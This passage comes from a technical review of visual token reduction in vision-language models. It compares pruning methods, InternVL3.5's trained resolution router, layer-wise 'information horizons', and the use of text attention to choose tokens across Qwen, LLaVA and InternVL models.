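On the four benchmarks shown, the thumbnail makes up only 15% to 18% of the tokens, yet it beats FastV on three and CDPruner on all four. Across all eight benchmarks, it averages about 22% of the tokens, which gives it a slight advantage in the last column. The result is similar for InternVL3-38B, where retention is 84.3% with the thumbnail and 74.3% with FastV.

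PRUDENT does far better than either, especially on documents. Its small guide model processes the full image and helps identify questions that need a larger budget. A good enough guide can therefore find headroom that uniform reduction misses. Beating FastV or CDPruner on InternVL3 isn't enough to show that a method's guidance is good, because a method can beat them without selecting any tokens.

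The thumbnail also preserves location, because a complete grid shows where everything is even at low resolution. Pruning leaves gaps in the grid. On one RefCOCO test split, InternVL3-38B scores 94.4 with the thumbnail alone and 94.6 with all tokens. With FastV pruning, it scores 55.1, though FastV keeps only 10% of the tokens and the thumbnail uses 21%. On LLaVA-1.5, pruning hurt this task most.

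*Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) finds that on video, too, lowering frame resolution matches or beats every pruning method tested. The paper gives Qwen3-VL-4B 16 frames and reduces the tokens to 50% or 25% (about 1,440 tokens). It attributes the result to pruning disrupting the position information that the model uses to track when things happen.

### How InternVL3.5 learns to use fewer tokens

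InternVL3.5-Flash has a second pixel shuffle that can reduce a tile to 64 tokens instead of the usual 256. A small classifier, the visual resolution router, chooses 64 or 256 tokens for each tile. Its input is the tile's features from the vision encoder, so its choice can't depend on the question.

*InternVL3.5* outlines two training stages, and *ViCO* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes them in more detail. In the first, consistency training, a frozen copy of the original model receives every tile as 256 tokens, while the model being trained receives some tiles as 64. Training minimises the difference between the two models' predicted probability distributions for the answer, measured by KL divergence. The whole model learns to give nearly the same answers from fewer tokens.

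The second stage trains only the router. For a randomly chosen tile, it computes

r = L(64 tokens) / L(256 tokens),

where L is the divergence from the frozen model's predictions. If r is below a threshold, compressing the tile does little harm, and the router learns to choose 64 tokens for tiles like it. Otherwise, it learns to choose 256.

Cui and colleagues set the threshold at the 60th percentile of recent values of r, so about 60% of the training tiles count as compressible, however much compression damages them in absolute terms. The reported token savings partly reflect this setting, so they don't show the most that the model could save.

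Compressing a tile saves three quarters of its tokens. The share of tokens saved is therefore 0.75 times the share of tiles compressed, as in the last column for InternVL3.5-8B:

| Benchmark | Original score | With router | Tiles compressed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 86.5 | 86.7 | 47% | 35% |
| TextVQA | 77.6 | 77.8 | 58% | 44% |
| OCRBench | 84.0 | 83.9 | 71% | 53% |
| MMStar | 68.5 | 67.5 | 67% | 50% |
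| POPE | 88.7 | 88.4 | 81% | 61% |

Across the nine benchmarks in this comparison, the 8B model retains 99.6% of its score with about 52% fewer tokens. The router compresses fewer tiles on ChartQA than on POPE, which is desirable because charts contain more small text than ordinary photographs.

*InternVL3.5* reports a separate set of scores with and without the router. With it, the 8B model's average falls from 80.2 to 79.8 and the largest model's from 85.0 to 84.5. Even on DocVQA, the 8B model drops only from 92.3 to 91.9. The losses are small but consistent, appearing in 34 of 36 comparisons across four model sizes and nine benchmarks.

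Only part of the paper's headline 4.05-times speed-up comes from the router. The figure is for the 38B model on 896×896 images, and it includes the gain from running the vision encoder and the language model on separate GPUs, which alone raises throughput from 2.71 to 5.06 requests per second. Adding the router raises it to 10.97, a further factor of 2.2.

### What trained compression says about headroom

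The second pixel shuffle adds to InternVL's existing fourfold reduction, so a compressed tile has one token for every 16 patches. The model tolerates this for about two thirds of its tiles, so the fourfold merging evidently left some redundancy.

Some of that redundancy comes from InternVL's enlargement of small images. It can produce 3,328 tokens for a 640×480 photograph. Cutting that number by 61%, the average reduction for POPE, would still leave about 1,300, more than three times as many as Qwen2.5-VL uses. So even if InternVL can work with half its tokens, Qwen2-VL may not be able to do so as easily.

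Most pruning methods can't match the router's result without training. When InternVL3-8B keeps 40% of its tokens, FastV retains 91.3% of its performance on the eight benchmarks in *Disagree to Prune*, and its DocVQA score falls from 91.7 to 78.6. PRUDENT retains 99.5%, so deleting tokens can work without retraining the large model, but it needs a second model's help. Cui and colleagues report that FastV and SparseVLM lose little overall at a similar compression ratio but get much worse at reading text.

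One advantage of trained compression over deletion is that the second pixel shuffle, like the first, passes every feature in a block to a trained projection. In the 8B model, the projection reduces 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 numbers to a vector of 4,096. This loses some information, but deleting a token loses everything in it that other tokens don't repeat.

The language model also adapts to compression, because consistency training exposes it to compressed tiles and corrects it when its answers change. Downsampling on Qwen2-VL has some of the same advantage without extra training, because the model already learned from images of many sizes.

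Results on other models are similar. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-grained MLLM Perception* trains a policy that sets the resolution of each image region before encoding. The policy beats VisionZip and DART in every setting except ChartQA at a 25% token budget. *VisCo* (2026) trains vision-language models to compress their own visual tokens with light adaptation. Across three models and six benchmarks, it reportedly avoids the severe losses that training-free methods suffer under heavy compression.

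Other methods train a model to recognize when a low-resolution image is enough. VisionThink, trained with reinforcement learning, starts with a low-resolution copy and can request the original if it needs more detail. *PACE* (2026) notes that such adaptive methods often require extra modules, learned routing or reinforcement learning, so their savings aren't available to someone who only wants to prune an existing model.

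InternVL3.5-Flash could also allow a controlled test of merging, which comparisons between model families can't provide. The same weights accept a tile as either 256 or 64 tokens, so an experimenter could override the router and run every image both ways. Removing the same fraction of tokens from each version with random pruning, FastV and DivPrune would then test both the headroom and parity predictions.

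## Find the layer at which the choice of token stops mattering

Most comparisons so far delete tokens before the language model or within its first few layers. At that depth, random pruning matches FastV on LLaVA-1.5 largely because FastV keeps too many tokens from the bottom of the image. Deeper in the language model, random pruning matches every guided method, including the diversity-based ones that beat it at earlier layers. By then the visual tokens have little left to add, so it no longer matters which ones remain.

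### Measuring what one token adds

Wu, Wang and colleagues followed this change layer by layer in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*. They score a visual token k at layer i, using a question with a known answer:

1. Run the first i layers with the whole image and the question.
2. Remove every visual token except k, run the remaining layers, and record the probability p_k of the first token of the correct answer.
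3. Remove k as well, run the remaining layers again, and record the new probability, p_text.
4. Take the difference, I_i(k) = p_k − p_text, as the information in token k at layer i.

If the correct first token has a probability of 0.40 with token k and 0.35 without it, k has a value of 0.05.

By layer i, the text tokens already contain information from the image, and p_text includes it. A value near zero can therefore mean that the text tokens hold what token k would add, even if k still describes part of the picture. Consistent with this, *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that discarding all visual tokens from layer 26 onwards lowered the GQA score only from 61.95 to 61.91, on what appears to be LLaVA-1.5-7B. Answering the questions still requires information from the image, so the text tokens must contain it by that layer.

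The measure scores each token in isolation, so it gives every duplicate full value, as does the similar test that Lee and colleagues ran for RI-Prune. The measure can also miss tokens that matter only together. For example, two tokens that each show half of a word may both score near zero, although together they give the answer.

It also requires the correct answer, so it can't serve as a pruning method. When Wu and colleagues removed the 75% of tokens with the lowest values at layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MME score rose by 27.8% and the TextVQA score by 6.1%. They conclude that low-information tokens distract the model. But a ranking based on the correct answer favours any token that makes the model more likely to give that answer, even if the token shows nothing relevant. This alone could raise the score on MME's yes/no questions.

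Wu and colleagues also tried removing one token from the full set instead of keeping only that token. The resulting ranking was no better for pruning and often worse, because the other tokens usually make up for the missing one. When they averaged the probability over the whole correct answer instead of using only its first token, they found the same drop in the deeper layers on TextVQA. Lee and colleagues masked tokens only at the input to the language model, so their results don't show how the values change with depth.

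### Where guided methods lose their lead

Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, by pruning at one layer at a time. When they removed 90% of the tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, no guided method beat random pruning on MME, POPE or ScienceQA from about layers 16 to 20 onwards. The layers given earlier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 21 on MME and 24 on TextVQA, come from tests that removed 87.5%.

The amount of information in the kept tokens shows a similar pattern. In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, most guided methods keep more information than random pruning does, and DivPrune and DART keep more than the attention-based methods. The gap narrows after layer 10, and from layer 14 random pruning keeps the most. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap on MME starts to narrow at layer 7 and has almost closed by layer 21. On TextVQA, it starts to narrow only at layer 21 and closes by layer 27.

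In these tests, a guided method may choose different tokens at each layer, so the choice and the depth change together. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* separates them by deleting the same low-saliency tokens at an early or a late point. Early deletion did more harm in all 24 comparisons, so depth matters even when the choice of tokens is fixed. The comparisons covered two models, two datasets, three deletion ratios, and both the vision encoder and the language model.

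### Information horizons

Wu and colleagues use the term "information horizon" for the layer after which a model can lose all its visual tokens with almost no loss in score. The table gives their approximate horizons, with the fraction of the language model's depth in brackets. The general-question benchmarks are MME, ScienceQA and POPE, and the text-reading benchmarks include TextVQA and OCRBench.

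| Model | Layers | Horizon, general questions | Horizon, reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 16 (50%) | 24 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 27 (96%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 20 (56%) | 34 (94%) |

The paper's experimental settings confirm that Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers. The conversion to fractions matters because Qwen2.5-VL's horizon for reading text is only three layers later than LLaVA-1.5's, but lies almost at the end of the network. The horizons come from accuracy curves with no fixed tolerance, so they could be off by a layer or two, and each layer of Qwen2.5-VL is 3.6% of its depth.

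The horizon limits how much computation this kind of pruning can save. Removing all visual tokens after layer 20 of 28 saves about 29% of the language model's operations on the image. Removing them after layer 27 saves about 4%, so this kind of pruning saves Qwen2.5-VL almost no computation when it reads text.

Longer answers require visual tokens in deeper layers. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all visual tokens at successive layers of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. Early removal did fairly little harm to single-token multiple-choice answers, but captions approached their original quality only when the visual tokens stayed until the later layers. Wu and colleagues measured their horizons on benchmarks with short answers, so those horizons are probably too early for captions.

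### What a late random step adds

Since the choice of tokens stops mattering late in the network, Wu and colleagues combined guided pruning in the early layers with random pruning in the late ones. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, keeping an average of half the visual tokens across all layers. The last column covers seven benchmarks, including the four shown.

| Method | TextVQA | InfoVQA | DocVQA | OCRBench | Score retention |
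|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 85.4 | 82.3 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 100% |
| DART | 82.1 | 64.4 | 88.5 | 75.5 | 92.7% |
| DART, then random | 82.7 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 77.9 | 93.9% |
| DivPrune | 83.1 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 96.7% |
| DivPrune, then random | 82.8 | 74.9 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.9% |
| DivPrune, then no visual tokens | 75.8 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 79.9 | 94.2% |

Adding the random step raises DivPrune's average by only 0.2 points, which is too little to matter, and slightly lowers its scores on TextVQA and OCRBench. OCRBench has 1,000 questions, so the loss of 0.8 points there is about eight answers, and a different random draw could plausibly reverse it. DART's gain of 1.2 points is more convincing because six of the seven benchmarks improve and none gets worse. Even so, replacing DART with DivPrune gains 4.0 points, more than three times as much as adding the random step to DART.

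Such gains come from keeping a few more tokens in the early layers, where they are more useful, and pruning more heavily later. DivPrune alone keeps 50% of the tokens throughout. The combined version keeps 53% at first and cuts this to 25% at layer 25, which gives the same average.

The results on LLaVA-1.5-7B support this explanation. At an average of 64 tokens per layer, DivPrune alone starts with 11% of the tokens and retains 92.4% of the score. With random pruning added at layer 20, it starts with 17% and retains 94.9%. Removing *all* visual tokens at layer 21 gives 94.6%, so the randomly chosen tokens in the last layers contribute almost nothing.

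On Qwen2.5-VL, those last visual tokens still matter for reading, but a random sample of them is good enough. Removing all of them at layer 26 lowers TextVQA from 83.1 to 75.8, while keeping a random 25% from layer 25 onward gives 82.8. The two thresholds therefore differ. On TextVQA, random pruning reaches parity at about layer 24, and the horizon comes at about layer 27.

These results also help estimate headroom, because UniPruneBench tested no removal rate below two thirds on this model. DivPrune can remove half of Qwen2.5-VL's tokens and still meet the 95% level on this mixture of benchmarks, but not on InfoVQA, where it retains only 90%, or 91% with the random step. Wu and colleagues did not test random pruning *before* the language model at this ratio, so their experiment doesn't show how much headroom random pruning has.

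### Why the horizon might lie deeper in newer models

Task difficulty explains why, within each model, the horizon is later for reading text than for general questions. It doesn't readily explain the difference between models, since LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL were tested on the same benchmarks. But the stronger model may get more of the difficult questions right, and those may need the image until later layers. Comparing horizons only on questions that both models answer correctly would remove this effect.

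Wu and colleagues attribute the later horizon to Qwen2.5-VL's greater visual ability. Denser tokens could also be a cause, because the language model might take more layers to extract information from a merged token. If density were the main cause, InternVL3.5's horizon should resemble Qwen2.5-VL's, since both models reduce patches fourfold. The two are similar on text, but on general questions InternVL3.5's horizon is at 56% of depth, closer to LLaVA-1.5's.

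*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) provides a further check by varying model size within families that all merge visual tokens fourfold. Sammani and Deligiannis removed every visual token 10 or 15 layers before the end on four benchmarks that require long reasoning (WeMath, LogicVista, MMStar and HallusionBench). The table gives mean score retention, calculated from the individual scores.

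| Model | Layers | Removed 10 layers before the end | Removed 15 layers before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 90.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 91.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 97.2% | 73.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 93.7% | 86.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 95.4% | 85.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64 | 99.4% | 89.4% |

The 4B and 8B models have the same number of layers, so comparing them tests the effect of capability separately from depth. If greater capability moved the horizon later, the 8B models should lose more when visual tokens are removed at the same layer, but they lose about the same amount. The 8B models are only modestly more capable, though, so this comparison could have missed a weak effect.

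Qwen3-VL-32B has a clearly later horizon than the 8B model when measured as a fraction of depth, but about the same or a slightly earlier one when counted in layers from the end. It retains 73.7% when the tokens are removed at 77% of its depth, while the 8B model retains 91.9% at 72%. The 32B model is both more capable and deeper, and these scores can't separate the effect of capability from that of depth.

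The two families also differ at the same size. With the tokens removed 15 layers before the end, InternVL3.5-8B retains 85.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 75.2%. Both have 36 layers, use a Qwen3 language model and merge patches fourfold, so something other than the merging ratio must cause the gap, such as the training data, the number of tiles or Qwen3-VL's DeepStack, which adds image features at several layers.

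None of these comparisons isolates the effect of built-in compression. To isolate it, one could train two matched models, one with 2×2 merging and one without, then remove all visual tokens at each layer in turn and record the first layer at which each model retains, say, 99% of its unpruned score. If that layer came later in the merged model, the result would support the density explanation.

Here too, running InternVL3.5-Flash with 256 and then 64 tokens per tile would be an approximation that takes less compute. If the 64-token version needs its visual tokens in later layers, capability can't be the reason. The result might not apply to the first reduction, from 1,024 patches to 256 tokens.

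### When the question helps to choose

Choosing tokens by the question's attention works better at some depths before the horizon than at others. *When Text Matters* (Kang, Park and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well this attention finds the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The study used 300 images from each of four benchmarks, with two questions per image.

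They divided each image into eight regions and hid one region at a time from the language model. They measured a region's importance by how much hiding it reduced the probability of the correct answer. They then compared the regions' importance ranking with their ranking by text-to-image attention at each layer. As a control, they swapped the attention between the two questions about the same image. If attention reflects the question, the regions important for a question should match that question's attention better than the other's.

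In the early layers, the match was weak and barely depended on which question supplied the attention. Both the match and the advantage of the right question became much stronger in the middle layers, and the advantage peaked at layer 22 of 36. FastV therefore uses text attention before it becomes informative, after only two or three layers. Kang and colleagues confirmed this with a pruning test, in which adding text attention in the first layer made the selection worse on all three models.

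The paper's own method first prunes tokens by attention in the vision encoder, then selects the final tokens from the remaining candidates by text attention at a later layer. The next table gives its mean score retention over eight benchmarks and the three models, with 80% of the tokens removed by the end. Total computation on visual tokens is the same in every row, so making the final selection at an earlier layer allows more candidates. The candidate shares are calculated from the paper's budget formula, assuming the final 20% stays fixed.

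| Layer of the final selection | Candidates kept until then | Score retention |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52% | 84.9% |
| 18 | 36% | 92.8% |
| 22 | 33% | 91.8% |
| 27 | 31% | 90.7% |

Selecting at layer 9 gives the worst result even though it has the most candidates. The decline after layer 18 is harder to interpret because fewer candidates reach the later layers. It doesn't mean that text attention gets worse, since by Kang and colleagues' measure text attention is slightly more specific to the question at layer 22.

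With the final selection at layer 18, the method retains 91% to 95% of the score at 80% pruning, depending on the model, and 83% to 91% at 90% pruning. The best of five other methods retains 79% to 85% at 80% pruning and 68% to 74% at 90%. Part of this lead comes from keeping more tokens. At 80% pruning, the method keeps 36% of the tokens for half of the layers and 20% for the rest, an average of 28%, while VisPruner and ZOO-Prune keep 20% throughout. In a fairer comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, with the same amount of computation, the method retains 94.8% and FlowCut, which prunes in stages, retains 85.3%.

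Another control isolates the choice at layer 18 by keeping the same candidates up to that layer, then using the original image-based ranking for the final cut. Ranking by text attention instead raises score retention by 9 to 18 points on InfoVQA and 5 to 13 points on ChartQA, but by only 0.1 to 3.8 points on MMStar, which depends less on small text. Halfway through these models, the choice of tokens still matters a great deal for reading charts and infographics.

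This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that guided methods lose their advantage at layers 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL (75% to 86% of its depth). Text attention is uninformative in the early layers and unnecessary in the last ones, so the question is most useful for choosing tokens in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues did not test random pruning. Drawing the final 20% at random from the same candidates at layers 18, 22 and 27 would show where this useful range ends in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.
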